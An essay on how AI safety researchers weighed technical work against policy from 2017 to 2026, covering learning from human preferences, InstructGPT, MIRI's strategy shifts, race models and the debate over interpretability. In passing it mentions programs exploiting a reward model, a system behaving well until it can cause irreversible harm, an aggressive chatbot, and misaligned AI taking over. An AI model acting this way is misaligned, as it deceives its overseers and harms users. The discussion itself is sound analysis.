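In 2017, when Dewey favored learning from humans over MIRI's theory, hardly anyone had tested either approach on a capable system. By then, deep learning had produced programs that could play video games and control simulated robots, and it would soon produce programs that wrote fluent text. All of these programs sometimes did things their designers didn't want, so researchers could test ideas for correcting them.

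The opportunity cost of working on theory rose as a result. A theorist in 2005 gave up few useful experiments because there was little to experiment on, but by 2020 a theorist who could also program was giving up the chance to test safety methods on some of the largest AI models in the world.

### Training a program on human preferences

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a score for how well the program is doing, and for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. A robot that earns points for a clean table may find ways to earn them that its owner would hate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had people compare examples of behaviour and let the computer work out the reward:

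1. A program acts in a game or simulation, and the researchers take clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long.
2. A person watches two clips and picks the better one, calls them equally good, or declines to compare them.
3. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It scores each moment of behaviour, and clips that people prefer should end up with higher totals.
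4. The first program learns by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. Its new behaviour supplies clips for further comparisons.

If the reward model gives two clips totals of R₁ and R₂, its predicted chance that a person will prefer the first is

e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂).

With totals of 3 and 2, this is about 73%. If people keep choosing the second clip, training adjusts the scores to make that choice more probable. The researchers also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

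The method needed little human effort. People judged less than 1% of what the program did, and each comparison took them three to five seconds. Most tasks needed between 15 minutes and five hours of feedback. With about an hour of feedback, the researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip, a task for which it is unclear how anyone would write a reward by hand. They had to keep collecting comparisons during training, or the program could exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

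According to Christiano, most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical. He expected serious problems with the method, because people cannot always tell whether an action will have good consequences, and a system might behave well until it was able to do irreversible harm. But he thought researchers would learn more about these problems by building the basic version first. He also thought much of the earlier alignment work was necessary only if learning from people required far too many judgements, so the 2017 experiments reduced the value of some existing theory.

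### InstructGPT

OpenAI next applied the method to language. Its model GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word in text from the internet, which is a different task from doing what a user asks. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and the team trained a reward model on the rankings. Finally, the team trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly, and called the result InstructGPT.

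People preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only information in the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The final training runs for the largest InstructGPT model used less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, aligning existing models was more cost-effective than training larger ones.

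The model still had obvious faults. It tended to accept false premises, and when a user told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. It had also learned the preferences of a small group of contractors, who agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues contrasted their approach with abstract work on systems that did not yet exist. They thought that frequent tests on real models were essential for improving alignment methods, but accepted that such tests miss problems that arise only in superhuman systems. Their main result is good evidence that a safety idea can work in a commercial product, but much weaker evidence on Dewey's question, which concerned aligning far more advanced AI. Christiano himself left OpenAI in early 2021 to return to theory.

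### Did the research speed up AI?

If human feedback can improve a model for users more than a hundredfold increase in its size, it is also valuable to a company that sells AI. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users by January. Some people in the safety field blamed research on human preferences for making AI profitable sooner and thereby hastening the arrival of dangerous systems. A separate, later criticism was that safety work weakens the case for regulation.

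Christiano defended the research in 2023. He thought it had made little difference to revenue so far, because imitating good examples worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it mattered commercially. He also thought it unwise to slow AI by keeping it from doing what people want, which he compared to lobbying against a better tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters turn against them. A delay could backfire, he argued, because people would underestimate AI for longer and progress might be more abrupt once they noticed what it could do.

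Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. One critic thought ChatGPT had a far larger effect because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft, and attributed at least half of this effect to human feedback. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that the critic meant $10 billion out of a total of $200–500 billion, a rise of 2–5%, which he could probably accept. But he estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated eight to sixteen.

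The critic later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was aggressive towards users in early 2023 and had apparently not been trained this way. Others blamed the aggression on poor training data or the chatbot's access to web search. The account of how Microsoft had trained it was partly guesswork, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

If other companies would have developed the method two years later, this research deserves less credit as well as less blame. In that case, the early work gave AI developers two years of better products and safety researchers a two-year head start on harder problems. Christiano valued it for that head start, but he admitted that much of it went to waste. He had planned to move on to more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other to help a human judge, but these needed models about a hundred times larger than he had expected.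 To him, the most convincing argument against the work's impact was that safety researchers could have let others develop the basic method and spent those years on ideas that worked with smaller models. Experimenters, like theorists, can therefore misjudge which early work will prove useful.

### Lost time as an opportunity cost

If a researcher's experiments make dangerous AI arrive sooner, everyone in the safety field has less time to prepare. The opportunity cost of the experiments includes that lost time, because the researcher would have preserved it by choosing other work.

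The total loss can be large because every other researcher loses time too. If AI arrives three days sooner, a hypothetical field of 300 people loses about two and a half years of combined work. If it arrives eight weeks sooner, the field loses about 46 years, which could easily exceed the effort that went into the experiments.

It also matters which weeks are lost. If dangerous systems arrive sooner and nothing else changes, the field loses time at the end, when it will probably have the most people and the most realistic systems to study. But a striking product may also make governments and scientists take the danger seriously sooner. The period of intense work could then be just as long, with the lost time coming from the quieter years before it. Christiano made a version of this argument, saying that bringing public attention forward by a week was no great loss because so little work to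 reduce the risk was happening each week in 2018.

### MIRI's engineering programme

MIRI also began to experiment, but on systems of its own design. In its fundraising plan, MIRI (2017) aimed to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers, and expected its annual budget to rise from $1.9 million to $3.5 million by 2019. MIRI (2019) reported that it had gained eight research staff, with a ninth about to start.

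*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) only outlined MIRI's new work. Most modern AI learns by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to a network's parameters, each intended to improve its performance. This works well but produces systems that are very hard to understand. MIRI wanted an equally general method whose workings would be clear from the start, even if it was slower and less efficient. Its engineers wrote software to test the researchers' ideas, while the theoretical work on agents continued separately.

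The new programme probably had a higher opportunity cost per person than the theoretical work had. Few of MIRI's mathematicians could easily have moved to experimental work elsewhere. But MIRI now wanted excellent engineers, preferably with machine learning experience, and one of its first recruits had spent four years at Google. Engineers like that could have run safety experiments at an AI company.

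In 2018 MIRI also decided to keep most new results private unless it had a specific reason to release them. Soares worried that insights about alignment might help others build more capable AI. Probability theory, for example, was central to developing programs that identify cats in photographs, even though it can't do this by itself. He also reported that researchers thought more freely when they didn't have to consider whether an idea was safe to share, and he doubted that outsiders would gain much from half-finished work. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. The policy was meant to keep MIRI's safety research from advancing AI capabilities, as critics later said human feedback had done, but it also kept other safety researchers from learning from MIRI's private results.

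Soares expected the most important insights to depend on earlier ones, which gives the research serial depth in Ord's sense. Yet the programme appealed partly because it could use many more people. Both can be true if each step involves a lot of programming, but extra engineers would then speed up the steps without reducing their number.

In December 2020, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* announced a change of course. Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. Progress had also been too slow, given how soon they thought AGI might arrive. Lack of money was not an obvious cause, since MIRI expected to spend over $7.4 million that year and had received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy.

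A MIRI employee later clarified that the organisation was cutting back the programme it had started in 2017, while work on the foundations of agency would continue. Results such as logical induction were unaffected, so the programme's failure should not be treated as the failure of agent theory. It does count somewhat against the judgement behind both programmes, because Soares had said that people who weren't excited by logical inductors probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. It gives little support to human feedback, since MIRI remained pessimistic about most of the alternatives too.

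Secrecy makes the episode much less informative than it could have been. When researchers publish a failed experiment, others can avoid repeating it and judge what went wrong. But outsiders know too little about MIRI's programme to choose between Soares's three explanations.

### Which work would happen anyway?

In 2020 the safety researcher Andrew Critch published *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, which scored each area out of ten for its usefulness against existential risk, how much people learn by working on it, and its neglect in 2015, 2020 and 2030. He called the scores entirely subjective.

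Critch gave agent foundations, the area that includes most of MIRI's theory, 3 for usefulness and 8 for educational value. Its neglect scores were 9, 8 and 7, so he expected it to stay unpopular. He gave only 1 for usefulness to preference learning, which includes Christiano's method, and to research on keeping AI reliable in unfamiliar conditions, whose neglect scores fell from 5 to 3 to 1.

Critch rated preference learning lower because companies already had strong reasons to build products that understand what people want. Similarly, he thought progress on reliability mostly lets companies release products slightly sooner. Christiano defended his own work on the same premise, that companies would have done it anyway, but he took this to limit the harm the research did, while Critch took it to limit the benefit.

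Critch was also lukewarm about theory. He thought a better understanding of how agents interact could help people build harmful systems as well as safe ones. He gave his highest score for usefulness, 8, to research on making AI accountable and on interpretability, which aims to explain how a system arrives at its outputs. Both could help governments and the public hold developers responsible. He argued that it is easier to make a rule a legal or professional standard if researchers have already shown that developers can satisfy it.

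Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, agreed that companies had strong incentives to align their systems. But he still put the risk of an existential failure of alignment at about 10% if nobody worked on alignment specifically for the sake of the long-term future. He was much more optimistic than Critch that existing institutions would handle the remaining problems.

Universities are another source of work that might happen anyway. One forum author estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI, compared with a few hundred people at most who worked on safety because of the long-term danger. Let C be the share of academic AI work that improves capabilities and S the share that addresses the safety of present systems. Let CS be the share of capabilities work that also helps present safety, and SL the share of present safety work that also helps with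 advanced AI. The relevant share of all academic work is then

(C × CS × SL) + (S × SL).

Suppose there are 90,000 researchers and, using invented shares, C is 80%, S is 5%, and both overlaps are 10%. The relevant work is then 1.3% of the total, equal to that of 1,170 researchers. The author discounted such work by 80% because most academics were not trying to solve the long-term problem, which leaves the equivalent of 234 researchers. A review of explicit safety research in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, so on these numbers academia was contributing about twice as much.

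But the result depends almost entirely on the discount applied to academic work. One commenter would not have been too surprised by a discount of 98%, which would reduce the academic contribution to 23 researchers. Another guessed that the explicit safety field had done about 70% of the valuable work, which in this example implies a discount of 96%. The same commenter thought two results from the small safety field in a single year were more important than the nine relevant contributions the author had found in two decades of academic work, which also suggests a discount above 80%.

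Totals can also hide gaps. A reader who helped hospitals adopt AI saw huge commercial pressure to make systems reliable, and objected that charitable funders were spending too much on work that companies had every reason to do. In his account, the safety field had moved from theory about agents to experiments on current models, mainly because people feared that larger language models would become dangerous. He still thought some experimental work was badly neglected, and believed that over 90% of research on explaining AI decisions did little to show how the models work. If safe AI requires both reliability and an understanding of the system's goals, more work on reliability can't make up for a lack of work on understanding those goals.

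### Research as preparation for decisions

Critch's scores and the estimate for universities concern how far research solves particular problems. Dafoe proposed a broader model in 2020, mainly for research on AI governance. He expected politicians, company executives, generals and others to face important decisions about AI eventually. Earlier research gives them assets for making those decisions well, including technical solutions but also a shared view of the risks, competent advisers, and the credibility and contacts those advisers need.

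Dafoe guessed that perhaps 80% of the value of governance research comes from benefits other than the answers it produces. He thought people also underestimated these benefits in technical safety research, though less so. He still suggested that most people focus on producing good research, presumably because poor research earns its authors little authority.

If Dafoe is right, a project can be worthwhile even if it fails to answer its question. Christiano's work at OpenAI taught people how to turn safety ideas into working systems, which he considered one of its main benefits. MIRI's private programme also trained people, but it could do much less to earn the trust of outsiders or introduce them to its ideas.

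Skills can also serve purposes their owners did not intend. Christiano thought the best case against his and his colleagues' work was that people who cared about safety had helped train language models at all. He considered this a more serious objection than any about human feedback.

The model does not settle whether technical or institutional work should come first. In an online forum debate on this question, one participant argued that strong global coordination was both necessary and sufficient for a good outcome, and that technical safety was plausibly neither. He reasoned that even an aligned superintelligence could overwhelm institutions not designed for it. If countries could agree never to build AGI, they could fall back on that agreement while researchers worked on safety for as long as they needed. He admitted that such an agreement was unlikely and that a permanent ban might itself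 be an existential disaster.

The second replied that a technical solution was clearly necessary, because winning an AI race does no good if nobody knows how to build a safe system. Coordination would help, but he could imagine one careful company building aligned AGI without it. He found that much more plausible than leaders such as Donald Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping agreeing to a permanent ban.

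The first argument gives technical work a larger role than it seems to, because the proposed agreement is mainly a way to buy time for that work. The second assumes that one company could finish the technical work early enough, and in 2020 MIRI itself gave up on its main programme partly because progress was too slow. Both arguments concern what humanity needs in total, but someone choosing a career has to compare how much one more person would add to each kind of work, and a necessary kind may already have enough people. The second participant accepted that progress on either problem makes the other easier, so he wanted people to pursue both. He would still advise someone equally good at both to choose technical work, because he thought it would be much harder to reduce existential risk by 5% through coordination.

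## 2022–2024: policy becomes the main rival for effort

Until late 2022, most debates about how safety researchers should spend their time compared one kind of technical work with another. Few people seriously considered slowing AI down. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of AI Impacts called this an error. She wrote that people in the field had spent a decade and a half trying to design a godlike machine of perfect goodness, found it very hard, and then rejected the idea of stopping dangerous AI because it would require coordinating many people. Grace wasn't sure that any particular attempt to slow AI was wise, but she mainly objected that people were much less ambitious about politics than about alignment.

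### Why slowing down seemed unavailable

One obstacle was the social ties between safety researchers and AI companies. A 2022 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022) imagined oil companies and environmental activists going to the same parties as members of one "fossil fuel community". AI safety was similar, since two of the biggest safety teams were at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. Grace drew three objections from the essay: that pressure would mostly slow careful American companies and let reckless ones win, that worldwide coordination looked hopeless, and that safety researchers would lose friends whose goodwill kept safety on the agenda inside the companies.

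Grace suspected other motives too. She thought some people hoped AI would arrive in time to extend their own lives, while others disliked obstructing anyone's project or immediately thought of sabotage. She had less dramatic measures in mind, such as companies agreeing in advance when to pause, funders moving money away from risky research, and governments limiting the supply of chips.

Grace also disputed the common view that technology is a path the world has to follow, listing valuable technologies that caution or ethics seemed to have slowed drastically, including nuclear power, geoengineering and human cloning. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year. Economic pressure to develop a technology can be weak even when nobody objects to it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed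 bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

These cases show that restraint is possible, but it may be harder with AI. One reader pointed out that countries had held back nuclear power while they went on building nuclear weapons. Another thought the problem was that AI advances in small steps. Nobody wants a machine that kills everyone, but a system 1% better than the last one usually benefits its developer, and developers disagree about which step would be fatal. One company that thinks the next step is safe can therefore expose everyone to the risk.

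### Races

Grace used simple games to examine the fear of losing a race. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other owns, worth 10. She then added a chance that any building at all destroys what both players own. One player's payoffs are:

| Chance of destruction if anyone builds | Neither builds | You build alone | Only the other builds | Both build |
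|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (arms race) | 0 | 9 | −10 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | −1 | −10 | −6 |
| 100% | 0 | −11 | −10 | −11 |

In the plain arms race, a player should build no matter what the other does. If building means certain destruction, a player should never build. If the chance of destruction is 50%, a player should copy the other, because holding back is better when the other holds back (0 against −1) and building is better when the other builds (−6 against −10).

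With these payoffs, if p is the chance of destruction, building alone yields 9 − 20p, so it is worse than holding back once p exceeds 45%. Against a rival who is certain to build, holding back is better only above 90%. Grace stressed that she had made the numbers up and that extinction is much worse than ten times the cost of research. If extinction is a loss of 100 units, the 45% threshold falls to about 8%. The 90% threshold stays the same because a rival who builds exposes you to extinction whether you build or not.

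The case for restraint in these games therefore depends heavily on whether each side can trust the other to hold back. This is a reason to work on verification, which is fairly technical. The games also assume that a second builder adds no danger. If racing makes both sides careless, joining in is a worse choice than the table implies.

Grace also built a model in which each side divides its effort between safety and speed. In her example, AGI that nobody has aligned has a 7% chance of causing doom. Your rival puts no effort into safety. If you put all of yours into it, you will certainly lose the race, but the rival will get half the benefit of your safety work. She found that you should still put everything into safety. In the simplest version of the reasoning, the winner is then half as likely to build an unaligned system, so the chance of doom falls from 7% to 3.5%. That gain outweighs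 the chance of winning you gave up, even though the rival is somewhat more likely to misuse a victory. The result depends on the rival using your research, and one of Grace's friends doubted that it would.

### Lost goodwill and badly made rules

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, had predicted that a campaign for regulation would fail and would make AI researchers see safety people as enemies. Grace answered that many AI researchers were worried themselves. The median respondent in surveys of the field put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 5–10%. She also objected to calling such a campaign a betrayal, because cooperation did not require one side to stay quiet while the other built something dangerous. She added that if safety researchers could not risk offending developers, plenty of other people could campaign.

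Rohin Shah, who had been more optimistic than Critch about existing institutions, remained sceptical of slowing down. He argued that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a slowdown, which could make it easier for a later misaligned system to take over. Public pressure might also lead to rules that bind companies with safety teams but miss those that deny they are building AGI. Finally, his own resources were limited, and he preferred to spend them on getting developers to use good alignment techniques. That last reason is an opportunity-cost argument, and it can be sound even if slowing down would be good.

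Others feared that ignorant officials would write bad rules. Grace thought ignorance mattered little if the aim was only to slow a broad area of activity, since clumsy regulation does that all the time. One reader doubted this, guessing that a ban on training runs costing more than $10 million might bring AGI slightly sooner, because researchers would look for better algorithms instead of enlarging their models. Grace's point holds for rules that make all AI work harder, but it is much weaker for rules that researchers can easily get around. Clumsy rules can also slow safety research along with everything else.

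She thought that even a short delay could be worth a lot, because research continues, politics changes and public opinion can shift quickly. In a hypothetical field of 300 people, a one-year delay adds 300 researcher-years, so one person's year of campaigning matches a year of research if it raises the chance of that delay by a third of a percentage point. With 3,000 people, a thirtieth of a point is enough. Campaigning for delay therefore becomes more valuable as the field grows, provided that the research is of some use.

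Grace's essay seems to have changed what people worked on. One reader who had hesitated over a draft later wrote that he and many others had changed strategy around the time the essay appeared. He was uneasy that the arguments that won support for slowing AI were often about jobs, copyright or disinformation, because he thought people who accepted them would also have to oppose a great deal of harmless technology.

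### MIRI's reversal

In January 2024, MIRI announced that it now ranked policy and public communication above research. It had changed course once before, around 2003, when it dropped its founding plan from 2000 to bring about superhuman AI as fast as possible, which assumed that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Its new aim in 2024 was an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. Without the political will for that, MIRI wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decide to. A later essay, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, also finds a strong case for "building the brakes", but says the hard questions are whether restraint is feasible and desirable in practice.

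Until recently, MIRI had put much more hope in a technical solution than in such an agreement. Then its hope for a technical solution fell and its hope for an agreement rose. Two modest changes like these can together reverse a ranking even if neither would alone. To use invented numbers, suppose an organisation gives technical work a 6% chance of success and policy a 1% chance. Technical work stays ahead if its chance falls to 3% or if the chance for policy rises to 4%, but policy leads if both happen. MIRI gave no figures. It said that policy efforts seemed very unlikely to save the world, but that every other plan it knew of seemed even less likely to.

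MIRI became less hopeful about technical work partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. It also judged that the field had made little progress and mostly worked on problems other than the main difficulty. In autumn 2023 it polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. The poll is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, since people who expect it soon are more likely to work at MIRI.

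The evidence for hope in governments was mostly that AI risk was getting attention. In March 2023, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. His article was the magazine's most-visited web page for a week, and according to Stewart it prompted questions at a White House briefing. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI scientists, spoke publicly about the danger. The heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December, MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, was one of sixteen people at a Senate forum that Chuck Schumer, the majority leader, opened by asking for their probability of doom.

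Page views and a polite reception from senators did not mean a treaty was close. A commenter on Grace's essay had argued that governments were unlikely to act on public fears while their scientific advisers thought the danger speculative. The commenter thought clearer evidence of danger would help more than claims of support that didn't exist. Others pointed to gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Governments were still funding it after a pandemic, although it had no powerful defenders. But the United States had imposed costly controls on the export of AI chips to China, which suggested that officials took AI more seriously. Those controls were part of a national rivalry, so they are weak evidence that Washington would restrain its own companies.

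MIRI thought alignment research would probably not have enough time unless policy provided it, so its policy campaign was partly an effort to give that research time to succeed.

### The dissent

Lisa Thiergart, who ran MIRI's research, disagreed with the ranking in a footnote to the announcement. Duleba writes in *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* that she had worked for several years in machine-learning labs and start-ups.

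Thiergart accepted that MIRI could help with a short push for effective regulation, but thought its greater comparative advantage in the medium to long term was research. She wanted MIRI to keep a substantial focus on research and to hire more people for experimental work. She also thought the research should change to support regulation, for instance by helping to develop safety standards, and that MIRI could draw on its years of agent theory to produce frameworks for that purpose.

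She thought the debate lacked strong technical arguments, ideally backed by experiments, for government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies. Philosophical arguments for the general public were, in her view, less scarce. She expected to achieve more by influencing companies and building agreement among academics than by hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. For at least the next year or two, she wanted priority given to the unsolved problem of how to regulate AI by measurement in a scientifically sound way, and she thought organisations outside the AI companies should help solve it.

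If she is right, technical and institutional work compete much less directly, because a regulator who wants to ban systems above some level of danger needs a test for danger, and lobbyists can't supply one. MIRI moved partway towards her view by starting a technical governance team under Thiergart. Stewart said the team would examine weaknesses in companies' safety policies and advise officials. It had two members in spring 2024 and aimed for five to eight by the end of the year. This was a smaller role for research than she had asked for.

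A commenter on the announcement defended theory, thinking that people might solve alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter said that only some 10 to 20 people had tried original approaches, and that many of them shared the same basic assumptions. Late nineteenth-century physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they were committed to absolute rest, and even Lorentz and Poincaré, who had many of the key ideas of special relativity, never gave up that commitment. Einstein then arrived at the theory very quickly. The commenter thought MIRI might be similarly stuck in its assumptions, and so wanted more support for people with independent approaches.

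Twenty failures are indeed weak evidence of hopelessness. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success, twenty independent attempts would all fail about 12% of the time, so that rate looks too high. If the chance was 2%, all twenty would fail about 67% of the time, and a hundred further attempts would have an 87% chance of producing at least one success. If the attempts shared assumptions, they amount to fewer than twenty independent tries, which makes the evidence weaker still. But nobody knows that the true rate is 2% rather than 0.02%, and histories of physics mostly cover people who succeeded. The commenter makes a good case for funding more newcomers with unusual ideas, but a weaker one for keeping MIRI's existing theorists, whose assumptions were in doubt.

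Another critic, who had told MIRI since 2011 that it was overconfident about solving alignment quickly, now thought it was overconfident that alignment was too hard. He put the chance of disaster from failed alignment at about 50%, which he considered more than enough to justify a pause. He feared that if MIRI built its public case on the difficulty of alignment and researchers then seemed to make progress, everyone who had called for a pause would lose credibility. A defender of MIRI's strategy replied that its message did not rest only on alignment being hard, but admitted that he would be much less keen on government intervention if he expected a technical solution in time.

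### What the change displaced

In its January announcement, MIRI said it would continue its alignment research. It later reported that the Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, had left at the end of June to work independently. But Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team as part of its change of strategy. He said that the process leading to this decision, and then applying for grants and looking for work, had used up much of his research time in the first half of the year.

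A lack of money does not seem to have forced the choice. MIRI expected to spend $5.6 million in 2024 and to end the year with $16 million, enough for just over two years. It had some reason to be careful, because it did not know how many of its alignment research funders would pay for policy work. MIRI recounted that its communications team had only two members at the start of 2024, and it expanded the team by hiring new staff, not by turning its theorists into campaigners. The policy work displaced theory inside MIRI, but how much theory was lost overall depended on whether people like Demski found other funders.

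Some of MIRI's supporters wanted the money to go to yet another cause, making people more intelligent. Soares and Yudkowsky both thought humanity should not attempt alignment until it had done this, so readers asked why MIRI didn't invest heavily in gene editing or brain emulation. One reply on MIRI's side was that it would probably do better to encourage others. Several readers thought such methods would take decades. If so, they depend on a halt to AI development even more than alignment research does.

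### Too many people looking inside models?

A parallel dispute concerned interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. In 2020 Critch had rated it among the most useful areas, and by 2023 it was popular with newcomers. That August Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught AI safety in France, criticized it in the essay *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. He argued that researchers were far from detecting deception by inspecting a network, that simpler methods could often do the jobs proposed for interpretability, and that even a complete understanding of models would leave other dangers, such as misuse. He thought too many junior researchers were choosing interpretability over other technical work.

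Defenders replied that a young science should not have to show practical results so soon, and that partial understanding of a model could still be useful. Much other alignment research would also have failed Segerie's test. But his point about talent does not depend on interpretability being useless, because the opportunity cost of one more beginner in a crowded field can be high even if the field is worthwhile. Beginners can still change direction fairly easily, and someone who can analyze a neural network's internals could also design the tests that Thiergart thought regulators lacked.

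Google DeepMind's interpretability team later changed direction. In March 2025 it reported disappointing results with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking a network's activity into parts that people can understand. A much simpler method was better at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team gave the tool lower priority, and in December 2025 it set out a more pragmatic approach, in which researchers start from a concrete safety problem and check their progress on measurable tasks instead of trying to reverse-engineer a whole network. This supports Segerie's doubts about interpretability's more ambitious aims. But the team stayed in interpretability and thought it could still do useful work there, so its change of direction doesn't show that the field had too many people.

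### MIRI's policy record

According to its communications strategy, MIRI's objective after 2024 was to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most advanced AI worldwide. Its governance team answered requests for comment from two American agencies and the United Nations on open-weight models, international governance and government purchasing of AI, according to a MIRI newsletter. It also did some work in Washington, though MIRI noted that its charitable status limited this.

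In late 2024 a reader complained that MIRI's year-end update gave hardly any details of its work. A staff member agreed, and thought donors could reasonably wait before giving. MIRI had spent much of the year hiring and preparing longer projects, including Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which appeared in September 2025. In 2026 MIRI helped promote a documentary, *The AI Doc*, and started AI StopWatch, a daily commentary on AI news. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) explains that StopWatch also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that people who don't worry about extinction will become more willing to hear about that risk.

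All of this shows what MIRI produced or, at best, the audience it reached. By late 2026 the major powers had not agreed to a halt, and no law or treaty clearly existed because of MIRI. Some companies paused parts of their work in 2026, but only after incidents involving their own systems. MIRI may have made officials more willing to act, though it would be very hard to separate its influence from that of Hinton, Bengio or ChatGPT, and much of the public alarm would probably have arisen without MIRI.

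Three years is a short time for such a campaign, and MIRI had said at the outset that the campaign would probably fail. MIRI also argued for starting before governments were ready to listen, because if a serious but survivable AI disaster changed their minds, they would need proposals already worked out.

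## 2025–2026: whether technical safety work weakens the case for rules

MIRI turned to policy because it had lost hope in technical work. In 2025 and 2026, other critics argued that technical safety research can do harm even when it succeeds. They made four logically independent claims: that the research takes people and money from institutional work, that it makes AI more useful and so speeds up its development, that it slows careful companies while reckless ones ignore it, and that it prevents the failures that would have persuaded governments to act.

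### People and money

In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, tried to count the people working on AI governance in the United States. Using organisations' websites and LinkedIn, he found the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He classified people mainly by job title, counting policy analysts as researchers and communications directors as advocates. He divided managers and support staff between the two groups according to what their organisations did.

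He left out government employees, most professors, and people who recruit, raise funds or run conferences. He also left out the ten people at his own group, because most of the field's institutional donors had refused to fund it and he expected its staff to need jobs elsewhere. Including them lowers the ratio to about 3.1. He did not publish the list because some organisations prefer not to be known for this work, but he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it.

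The count is weak evidence of whether technical work draws people away from policy, because governance research and advocacy are both institutional work and Green-Lowe excluded technical alignment researchers. He complained that policy people write too much and talk to too few politicians.

He thought advocates should outnumber researchers, because governance research helps mainly by making advocates more effective. A surveyor is very useful to a thousand builders, but if there are only two builders, turning one into a full-time surveyor is a mistake, because even together they could build only a couple of houses. For example, if the effect on policy equals the number of advocates times the square root of the number of researchers, 56 advocates and 202 researchers have an effect of about 796. Moving 50 researchers into advocacy raises this to 106 × √152, or about 1,307, a gain of 64%.

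This formula is invented, and it assumes the 50 researchers would be as good at advocacy as current advocates. Green-Lowe said the best advocates are outgoing and read strangers well, and that these traits are uncommon among researchers. He would accept some loss of quality, just as a surveyor who needs six months to learn carpentry can still add more houses than a surplus surveyor. The formula also leaves out people outside the field, such as journalists, unions and civil servants. They can use a good proposal too, so the researchers may have a larger audience than 56 advocates can reach.

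*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* provides better evidence on displacement because it counts both technical and non-technical safety work. It estimates that the equivalent of 300 full-time people worked on technical safety in 2022 and 100 on non-technical safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. Its estimates for 2025 are about 600 and 500. The non-technical share rose from 25% to 45% while the number working on technical safety doubled.

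These figures are rough estimates from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. One reader noticed that *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* had revised its older estimates upwards, and thought the current technical figure might be too low by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The non-technical figure may be too high, since an employee of a research centre counted as 25 people guessed that only about a quarter of the centre's work concerned the governance of advanced AI. Company staff are especially hard to classify. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people working on safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight.

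Even allowing for large errors, policy work seems to have grown quickly alongside technical research. It might have grown faster without that research, and nobody has a comparison like Borjas and Doran's, in which some fields received newcomers and others received almost none. But the whole AI safety field is tiny, while Britain alone had about 690,900 green jobs in 2023, so either side could find plenty of people to recruit from outside the field.

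Technical and policy work may also attract different people. One commenter complained that effective altruism attracts technically minded people who have little interest in policy and may underrate it. If so, few of them would have gone into policy anyway. Students are easier to draw away from policy. A review of about three years of writing about hiring found that young people had strong routes into technical research and weaker ones into policy, so a student who could do either may choose research because someone offers her a place.

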